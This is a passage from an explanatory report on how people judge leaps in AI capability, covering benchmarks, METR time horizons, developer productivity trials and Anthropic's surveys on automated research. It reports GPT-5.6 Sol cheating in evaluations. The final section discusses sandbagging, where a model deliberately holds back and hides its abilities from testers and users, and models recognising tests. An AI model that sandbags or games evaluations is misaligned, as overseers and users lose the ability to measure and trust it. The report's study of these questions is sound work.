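Valentine suspected that AI companies were partly cheating by training on test answers. Valentine also argued that most benchmarks resemble exams, with short, self-contained questions, whereas scanning for security flaws requires understanding a large body of code. The models also reported possible flaws that ZeroPath had told them to ignore, seemingly because they favored answers that sounded clever.

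An OpenAI employee who runs evaluations replied that the gains were real but narrow, with overwhelming evidence of progress in mathematics and tightly defined coding, and weaker evidence for broad, fuzzy tasks. Another reader pointed to the search company Kagi's private tests, whose questions were not online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% on them and its predecessor 44%, although Valentine had hardly noticed that upgrade.

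Other readers asked whether ZeroPath had tested the new models fairly, since a harness built around one model can limit its successor's performance. Someone doing similar security work had seen the same pattern but could not tell whether OpenAI's reasoning models lacked the ability or needed different prompts that the team had not yet worked out. Another reader thought the job was too long for any model of the time. If every model nearly always fails at a task, the results won't show which model is better.

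Security work changed a great deal over the following year. A reader asked whether things were different since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and the reply, apparently from Valentine, was "Completely different". In February 2026, *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), described models' progress at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. *OpenAI Codex Security* (Pentest_Sarah, 2026), a forum post relaying press reports, said OpenAI's scanner had found 10,561 serious flaws in 1.2 million code changes, or about one in every 114, though the count doesn't show how many were false alarms. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety framework, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026).

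A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever said that models could already find flaws for people who tried hard, but that now "you don't really have to try very hard". Some of the ability that Valentine missed may therefore have existed in early 2025 but needed more effort to elicit than ZeroPath put in. Valentine was probably right about how little the new models improved ZeroPath's scanner, but the wider conclusion failed to detect real gains in capability.

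### GPT-5 and the models in between

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people called it a disappointment. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published that day, described a shift from giant leaps to incremental gains across the industry. Measurements at launch partly supported this. Wildeford's *GPT-5* reports that the model was about level with Google's and xAI's best on hard science questions and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on two puzzle tests. It improved on a difficult mathematics test, but only in line with the existing trend. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* points out that OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice, which gave users another reason to be unhappy.

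METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is a measure that can span several generations. METR times skilled people on well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so it measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work.

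GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous leader. The forum user tdko, who collected these figures, thought GPT-5 would probably be the biggest release of the year, but by November Opus 4.5 had a horizon more than twice as long as GPT-5's.

Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 instead. GPT-5's horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. Epoch AI also found large gains on popular benchmarks in both periods, but it had looked for tests on which the earlier model struggled, which left plenty of room for improvement. The horizons are therefore better evidence.

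These figures imply a horizon of about five and a half minutes for GPT-4. GPT-5's published horizons at the 50% and 80% levels also give a rough formula for the chance of success,

*P* = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)^0.8],

where *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. If the same formula holds for all three models, GPT-4 would complete about 8% of two-hour tasks, o3 45% and GPT-5 53%. By the method used earlier for ten-point differences, a user would need about 13 tries of each model to tell GPT-5 from GPT-4 reliably, but about 600 to tell it from o3.

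A large total change can therefore feel small when it comes in many steps. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, among others. o3 had already made almost nine-tenths of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, measured in doublings of the horizon. People who tried each model as it came out had seen most of the leap before August, while someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have seen it all at once. Wildeford called GPT-5 a small step for intelligence but "a giant leap for normal people".

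Competition also made the steps between leading models smaller. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times. The typical leader held its place for about seven weeks, which left little time for the next one to become much better.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributes talk of a slowdown to people's expectations. It also points out that GPT-4 seemed useful for real products, while GPT-3.5 had been little more than a proof of concept. That may be partly why GPT-4 felt like a larger leap. People split fairly evenly in blind comparisons of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, but these did little to show how much more capable GPT-5 was because they left out the hardest tasks.

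A good objection to Epoch AI's comparison, though, is that it treats each multiplication of the horizon by the same factor as an equal amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for a model rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

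Much of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 lies in this flat stretch. Excluding it reduces GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 from 25-fold to about 4.6-fold (30 minutes to 137 minutes), but GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 only from 36-fold to about 13-fold (9 seconds to 2 minutes). By this measure, people who felt that GPT-5 was a smaller leap than GPT-4 were right, though those who saw almost no progress were still wrong.

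Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure can show how large a leap was. One more point on a benchmark can mean a small or a large gain in ability, whereas each degree on a thermometer marks the same rise in temperature. Scores can still usually show which of two models is better. If Lewis is right, neither Epoch AI nor a disappointed user could establish that one generation's leap was bigger than another's.

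### The sudden shift in coding agents

In late 2025 many programmers reported that coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps, had suddenly become good enough to trust with real work. Willison later called November an inflection point. If capability had jumped that month, METR's horizons should have risen well above their earlier trend.

Felt leaps between model generations did not clearly match measured ones. In November METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and called the model an on-trend, incremental improvement. Its later estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 50 minutes (290 minutes), a figure that METR researcher David Rein discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The size of the jump is uncertain because METR thought the true value for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could be anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes, a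 range that includes the estimate for Opus 4.5.

It also depends on which trend one uses. In March 2025 Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* later put growth at about ten times a year, compared with three times a year before 2024. Opus 4.5 came three and a half months after GPT-5. At ten times a year, the horizon would roughly double in that time, and it actually grew 2.1-fold.

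According to Epoch AI, the rate of improvement rose by 90% on its own index in April 2024 and by 40% on METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both accelerations came more than a year before programmers felt the shift. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, so METR's data are better evidence of the long trend than of whether one model in November departed from it.

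Models released over the next few months had even less certain time horizons. The table gives figures from METR's data, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
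| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in about three months, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. Someone who used agents only for work that had to succeed most of the time would have seen the smaller improvement. METR was also running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its method had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

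Some later evidence suggests a break at about the right time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how fast the company's models were improving, with access to confidential information. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities had advanced roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

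Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the published points quite well. METR's page of time horizons did not list a Mythos model until May 2026, months after programmers had reported the shift.

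Even if progress doubled in speed in October 2025, that would not explain a sudden change by November. After two months at double speed, models would be only two months ahead of the old trend. Users might notice the difference over a year but hardly over a few weeks.

A more likely explanation is that agents crossed a threshold of usefulness. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand, while explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 30. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the job anyway. When the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average time in minutes is

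30 + (1 − *p*) × 60.

This is less than 60 only if *p* is above 50%. At 45% the agent wastes three minutes on average, and at 55% it saves three. The agent has improved by only ten percentage points, but a sensible programmer would go from never using it for such jobs to always using it. The programmer would probably then learn to write better instructions and find other uses, which would make the change feel even larger.

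But a smooth rise past a threshold can still feel gradual. By the formula for GPT-5, a model's horizon must grow 32-fold before its success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 20% to 80%. That takes about 18 months if the horizon grows tenfold a year. Programmers would feel a shift within weeks only if many of their own tasks became worth delegating at about the same time.

This could happen because the average combines tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A particular kind of job can therefore go from nearly always failing to nearly always working in one or two releases. Programmers who give agents the same few kinds of job would see a much sharper jump than METR's average shows.

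Research by Nguyen and Fithian gives some further support to programmers' impressions. Doublings of the horizon were easy below 30 minutes, but each one after that required a larger gain in ability, so ability may have been accelerating even though the line on METR's chart is steady. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025, so this acceleration would have begun months before November and can't explain why people noticed it then.

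Progress on real jobs may also have lagged behind progress on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The estimates came from a different index rather than METR's tests, and the figures are from 2026. But if a similar lag existed earlier, it would help explain why progress on benchmarks accelerated in 2024 and programmers noticed only in late 2025.

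The trend data thus give little reason to think that capability jumped in November 2025. They fit better with fast progress that began in 2024 and made agents worth using for many people at about the same time. The tools probably did suddenly become useful to the programmers who said so, but those who inferred that the models had suddenly become much more capable were probably mistaken.

### GPT-6 Astra and tests that ran out of room

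When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, some early testers were extremely impressed. The newsletter Latent.Space, which had used more than 20 billion tokens, called Astra one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Astra had chosen and trained other models, labelled data, and built and debugged whole systems. One project took two days and cost about $100, and the writer considered it equivalent to the work of a paid junior engineer.

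This test was unusually thorough and readers could inspect the results, so it is good evidence that Astra could do the work. It is much weaker evidence of a leap from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, because the review did not give Sol the same projects. Latent.Space was doing similar work with rival models but wrote about Astra because OpenAI had given it the most access. Latent.Space expected its lessons to apply to other leading models too.

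On the day of the review, Artificial Analysis gave Astra and Sol the same score, 61, on its Intelligence Index. On its coding index, Astra was only two points ahead, though it used a third as many tokens as Sol. Some testers may have noticed the efficiency more than any gain in ability. In OpenAI's simulation of computer work, Astra succeeded on 72.6% of tasks at about 40 minutes each, while Sol succeeded on 65.7% at about 75 minutes each. A user could easily miss seven extra successes in a hundred tasks but would probably notice if each task took about half as long.

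OpenAI's announcement gave far more dramatic scores, including 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded this score using a "Provider Adapter". In the foundation's standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% even at maximum reasoning effort. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do when well equipped, and the lower score is better evidence of how it performs in a general setup. Either score can show how much better Astra was than Sol only if Sol ran in the same harness. If Astra's 99.9% were compared with an older model's score in the standard harness, up to 37 points of the apparent leap could come from the setup.

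On 29 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put another new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, five points above GPT-5.6 Sol and one below Astra. Astra was therefore six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tied with less than four weeks before.

The tests had changed. At launch, the index included GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. By the end of the month, Artificial Analysis had dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond and was reporting results from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Harder tests can reveal a difference that easier ones miss, but the new tests may also have suited Astra for other reasons, so the six points can't all be attributed to a difference the old index missed.

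The formula derived from GPT-5's horizons shows how this ceiling effect works. The table compares a model with a 5-hour horizon to one with a 10-hour horizon, assuming the curve keeps the same shape.

| Time the task takes a person | Success with a 5-hour horizon | Success with a 10-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 94% | 96% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 64% |
| 40 hours | 16% | 25% |

A person who gives both models ten-minute tasks would need to try each model about 1,100 times to detect the difference reliably. With five-hour tasks, about 200 tries per model would be enough, but that is still far more than people usually make before posting a review. If the old model never fails at a user's tasks, more tries won't show that its successor is more capable. The user can notice only that it is faster, cheaper or more pleasant to use.

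Later evaluations mostly support the claim that Astra was a real advance, but they differ on how large it was. Epoch AI's index put Astra four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematical part. The clearest evidence of a leap comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measured how well Astra solved problems without writing out its reasoning. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra had nearly reached the top of their test, but even its lowest plausible value, 8 minutes, was ahead of the forecast. Most users would never see this ability directly, because they let the model reason first.

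On ordinary time horizons, Astra seems to have continued the trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's updated chart in November placed Astra among models that could finish tasks lasting about a working week. Horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. Comparing Astra directly with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is difficult because Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated. METR (2026) found in June that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness.

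METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also included tasks that a program cannot grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who used Astra mainly for such work could have found it disappointing while a programmer found it astonishing, and both could have been judging it accurately.

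By mid-November, Artificial Analysis was scoring the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol level with the original Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra above both. But the original Astra had already scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its better setup and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, so its successor could hardly score higher on either.

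## Whether people can judge how much AI speeds up their work

When tests can no longer distinguish two models, people often look at how much faster they work with the new one. Most people know roughly how long their work takes, but to judge the speedup they also have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Experienced software developers guessed badly in a 2025 trial.

### METR's 2025 trial

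*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by METR. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features that the projects needed. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

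Each developer listed tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. On those 136, they could use any AI tool, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best available at the time.

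Developers who choose when to use AI may save it for the tasks that suit it, which would make it look more helpful than it is. The coin toss prevented this. Listing the tasks first also kept developers from seeming more productive by splitting one job into several small ones.

Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average than tasks without it. By chance, they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After the researchers adjusted for difficulty, the slowdown was 19%. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been very small or quite large. The table compares the 19% estimate with what people believed.

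| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before the work | 24% less |
| The developers, after the work | 20% less |
| The trial's measurement | 19% more |

The outside experts could earn money for accurate forecasts, but they were even further out than the developers.

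### Why the developers got it wrong

The developers were fairly good at estimating how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. The researchers calculated the slowdown from times the developers had recorded themselves.

The developers misjudged how long their tasks would have taken without AI. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% must believe the task would otherwise have taken 149 minutes. Ordinary work never corrects this belief, because a developer can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI.

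No developer could have worked out the answer from their own results either, because each completed only about 15 tasks. The estimate from all 246 tasks was uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction. With 15 tasks, the uncertainty would be roughly four times as large, or about 75 points.

But luck doesn't explain why the developers' average estimate was so far off, since independent errors would mostly have cancelled out. It seems more likely that their expectations shaped what they remembered, as in the placebo experiments. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and after doing the work they still thought they had saved 20%.

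AI may also have made the work feel faster by making it easier, although the trial did not test this. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. In the screen recordings the researchers analysed, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a somewhat larger share doing nothing visible.

Misjudging AI may even have caused part of the slowdown. Developers were free to ignore AI when they were allowed to use it, so anyone who had realised that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including excessive optimism about AI. The others were:

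- The developers already knew their projects extremely well.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.
- The models' work was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output.

The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including unfamiliar software and outdated models. They cautioned that the trial was too small to establish any single cause.

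It was unclear how well the trial drew out the models' abilities. Developers used few tokens, and the models might have done better with more effort, so the trial is weak evidence of their full capability. In separate early tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the main part of a solution for some of the same projects, though it tended to leave out documentation or tests. Becker and colleagues thought AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

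### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now reduced task time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

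Both results are consistent with AI having no effect. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticized people for citing the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost even though METR had said the data were unreliable.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

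Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the tasks on which it makes no difference, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the benefit.

These estimates are probably lower bounds, but other problems with the trial make that uncertain. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI, so the times with and without AI were not always for equally good work.

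The refusals also reflect hands-on impressions, and these developers gave up $50 an hour for work on tasks of their own choosing. A refusal is therefore better evidence that someone sincerely believes AI helps than praise posted online, because a person who praises a model online loses nothing if the praise is wrong.

Developers' wish to keep using AI is much better evidence that they believe it speeds them up than that it does. In the first trial, most developers kept using Cursor even though AI was slowing them down on average. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People might pay for an Uber to avoid that walk even when traffic makes the car slower.

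### Faster work and more valuable work

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, PhD students, founders and managers, about their gains from AI. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers to three differently worded questions were between 1.4 and 2 times.

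Both answers can be true, because AI changes which tasks people do. In an example based on METR's, a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher could say that AI made them 3.9 times as fast. But they would never have built the website without AI, and it may have added little to their research.

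METR distinguishes between AI's effects on the tasks people did before, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work. In the example, AI has no effect on the earlier tasks, a very large effect on the current ones, and perhaps a small effect on value. A user who reports only the 3.9 is telling the truth, but anyone who takes it as the growth in useful output will greatly overestimate the benefit.

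The respondents were not a random sample. METR found many of them through GitHub, X and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Two of the questions about value also gave noticeably different results, though METR expected them to match.

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group METR examined. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their estimates more realistic or led them to overcorrect. Their work may also benefit less from AI. METR leaned weakly towards the view that its staff were more realistic, but had no way to test it.

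METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more claims because the descriptions did not fit what it knew of AI agents' abilities. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

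Seven extreme answers can't show how accurate the other 342 were. But reports like these spread well online, and METR did not confirm a tenfold gain in value in any of the seven.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. The answers varied enormously, and the sacrifice was hypothetical, whereas developers who stayed out of METR's trial gave up real pay.

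A team doesn't always get faster when its members do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work records from 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, the delay was in code review, where colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A developer who correctly judged that they were writing code much faster could therefore still misjudge how much faster the product was improving.

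### Comparing two models directly

Trials that compare AI with no AI become harder to run as fewer people agree to work without it. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave everyone AI, randomly assigning each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of their own working time to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model run faster.

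People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is more direct evidence about capability jumps than METR's earlier trials provide, because it compares two models on the same work. Participants also could not withhold tasks that suited AI, and the program's running time is easy to measure.

It was still only one task, and it suits AI well because a model can keep trying changes and timing the result. The difference might be much smaller for work without such a test, such as planning a product.

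### Staff surveys as evidence of capability

Anthropic has relied on its employees' impressions to assess whether a model could automate AI research. Such a model might greatly speed up the development of more powerful and more dangerous systems. If the employees' impressions are wrong, the company could misjudge that risk.

Early surveys were small. In one, described in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the company's account of how it tested the model), none of the seven researchers thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 15% to about 100%. Four of the seven credited most of the gain to the Claude Code harness rather than to the improved model. A survey that asked only about productivity would not have separated the harness's effect from the model's.

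In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They reported a productivity gain of 50%, two to three times the previous year's figure, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. METR's first trial had just found that AI slowed people down, but it involved different people doing different work, so the Anthropic staff may have judged their own productivity correctly.

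Anthropic listed an "internal model use survey" among its autonomy evaluations for Claude Opus 4.5, alongside tasks such as training a language model. METR says fewer than 20 people took part in the survey. For Opus 4.6, the survey became the main evidence because the model scored so highly on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer rule much out.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes that survey, which sixteen employees answered. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

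Five of the sixteen participants gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

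METR thought that contacting only the people with worrying answers could make the results more reassuring, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. It also criticised the survey's wording, which included a statement to employees that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a key table of questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

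Anthropic's employees might underestimate a model in one part of a survey and overestimate it in another. When people estimate their own speed-up, they may count work they would never have done without AI. When they judge whether a model could replace a colleague, they have to imagine what it could do with better tools and more careful elicitation. METR was especially doubtful that people could judge this for a model they had hardly used.

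METR still agreed that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any relevant field. It advised Anthropic to survey more people, use neutral wording, include an answer option such as "less than 1%", and report how long each person had used the model.

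Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. It concluded in the system card that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. A larger poll reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a mistake that most respondents share. In METR's first trial, 54 machine-learning experts were on average no more accurate than 16 developers.

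Later assessments combined employees' impressions with more tests. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one Anthropic employee and a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on a contest in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, together with a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

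The questions also became broader. METR had complained that ruling out full automation was not enough, because a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up research enormously. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

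By August, Anthropic's own estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was close to an important level, a factor of two. Its public document that month said that AI had accelerated the research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

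METR's October assessment of the company also drew on employee surveys, and found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models. Estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

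The result concerned the company's progress on well-defined tasks, so it cannot confirm how much faster individual employees worked. Their work could speed up more than the company's progress, because research also depends on computing power and how long experiments take.

### The size of the benefit and its growth

People can misjudge how much AI helps them and still be right that it has started to help more. Suppose a developer believes that an old tool cut task times by 20% and a new one cuts them by 40%, when in fact the old tool added 20% and the new one makes no difference. Both estimates are too high by 40 percentage points, but the developer is right that the new tool is 20 points better.

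The evidence that people misjudge the size of the benefit is fairly strong. In the 2025 trial, the speedup developers believed they got differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points, though this is the only study METR knows of that compared beliefs and measurements for the same people. METR also notes that surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments. But most of the other experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while the surveys mostly cover later and better models, so some of the gap between surveys and experiments may be real progress.

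There is much less evidence on whether people misjudge the growth in how much AI speeds up their work. Respondents to METR's survey thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, an increase by a factor of about 1.5. AI made tasks take 19% longer in METR's first trial and 18% less time for the developers who returned for the second, which is also an improvement by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.82).

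The match may be a coincidence. The survey asked different people about value rather than speed, and they gave the first figure from memory a year later. Only ten of the original sixteen developers returned for the second trial, and they withheld some tasks. Even if we ignore those problems and treat the trials as independent, their intervals are consistent with an improvement of anywhere from about 1.05 to 2 times. Still, the comparison gives no sign that people misjudged the growth in AI's benefit as badly as the 2025 developers misjudged its size.

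People's errors in judging their speedup could also change over time. As AI makes more low-value tasks worth trying, people may count more of them when judging how much faster they work. Running several agents at once also makes it harder to know how long anything took. Both would make the benefit seem to grow faster than it did.

Experts can also underestimate the speed-up. METR's finding about Anthropic surprised many people, including METR's own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz was surprised by their reaction. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. These were forecasts about a company, not impressions of a model, but they suggest that people who know about past overestimates can still underestimate AI's effect.

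A better test would have the same people use an old model and a new one on randomly assigned tasks, then guess the difference before seeing their times. METR's November pilot had a similar design, but each person used only one of the two models.

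## Whether a model that hides its abilities would deceive users, testers or both

Trials and impressions both record what a model does, so either could underestimate a model that sandbags, or deliberately holds back. Such a model could mislead users, testers or both, depending on when it held back. Leading models often recognise tests, and they can sandbag when researchers prompt or train them to. There is very little evidence that any model has sandbagged spontaneously outside experiments designed to tempt it.

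### Four problems that look alike

Users who say that a model is holding back may be describing any of four problems. The model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing poor work and presenting it as its best. The user may have given it a vague prompt or a bad harness. The model may be refusing part of the request, though it usually makes that clear. Or the company may have changed the product, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort.

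*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports frequent refusals but no confirmed sabotage in tests of whether models would sabotage research. Someone who saw only how little work the models had finished might have suspected sabotage or thought the work was too hard for them.

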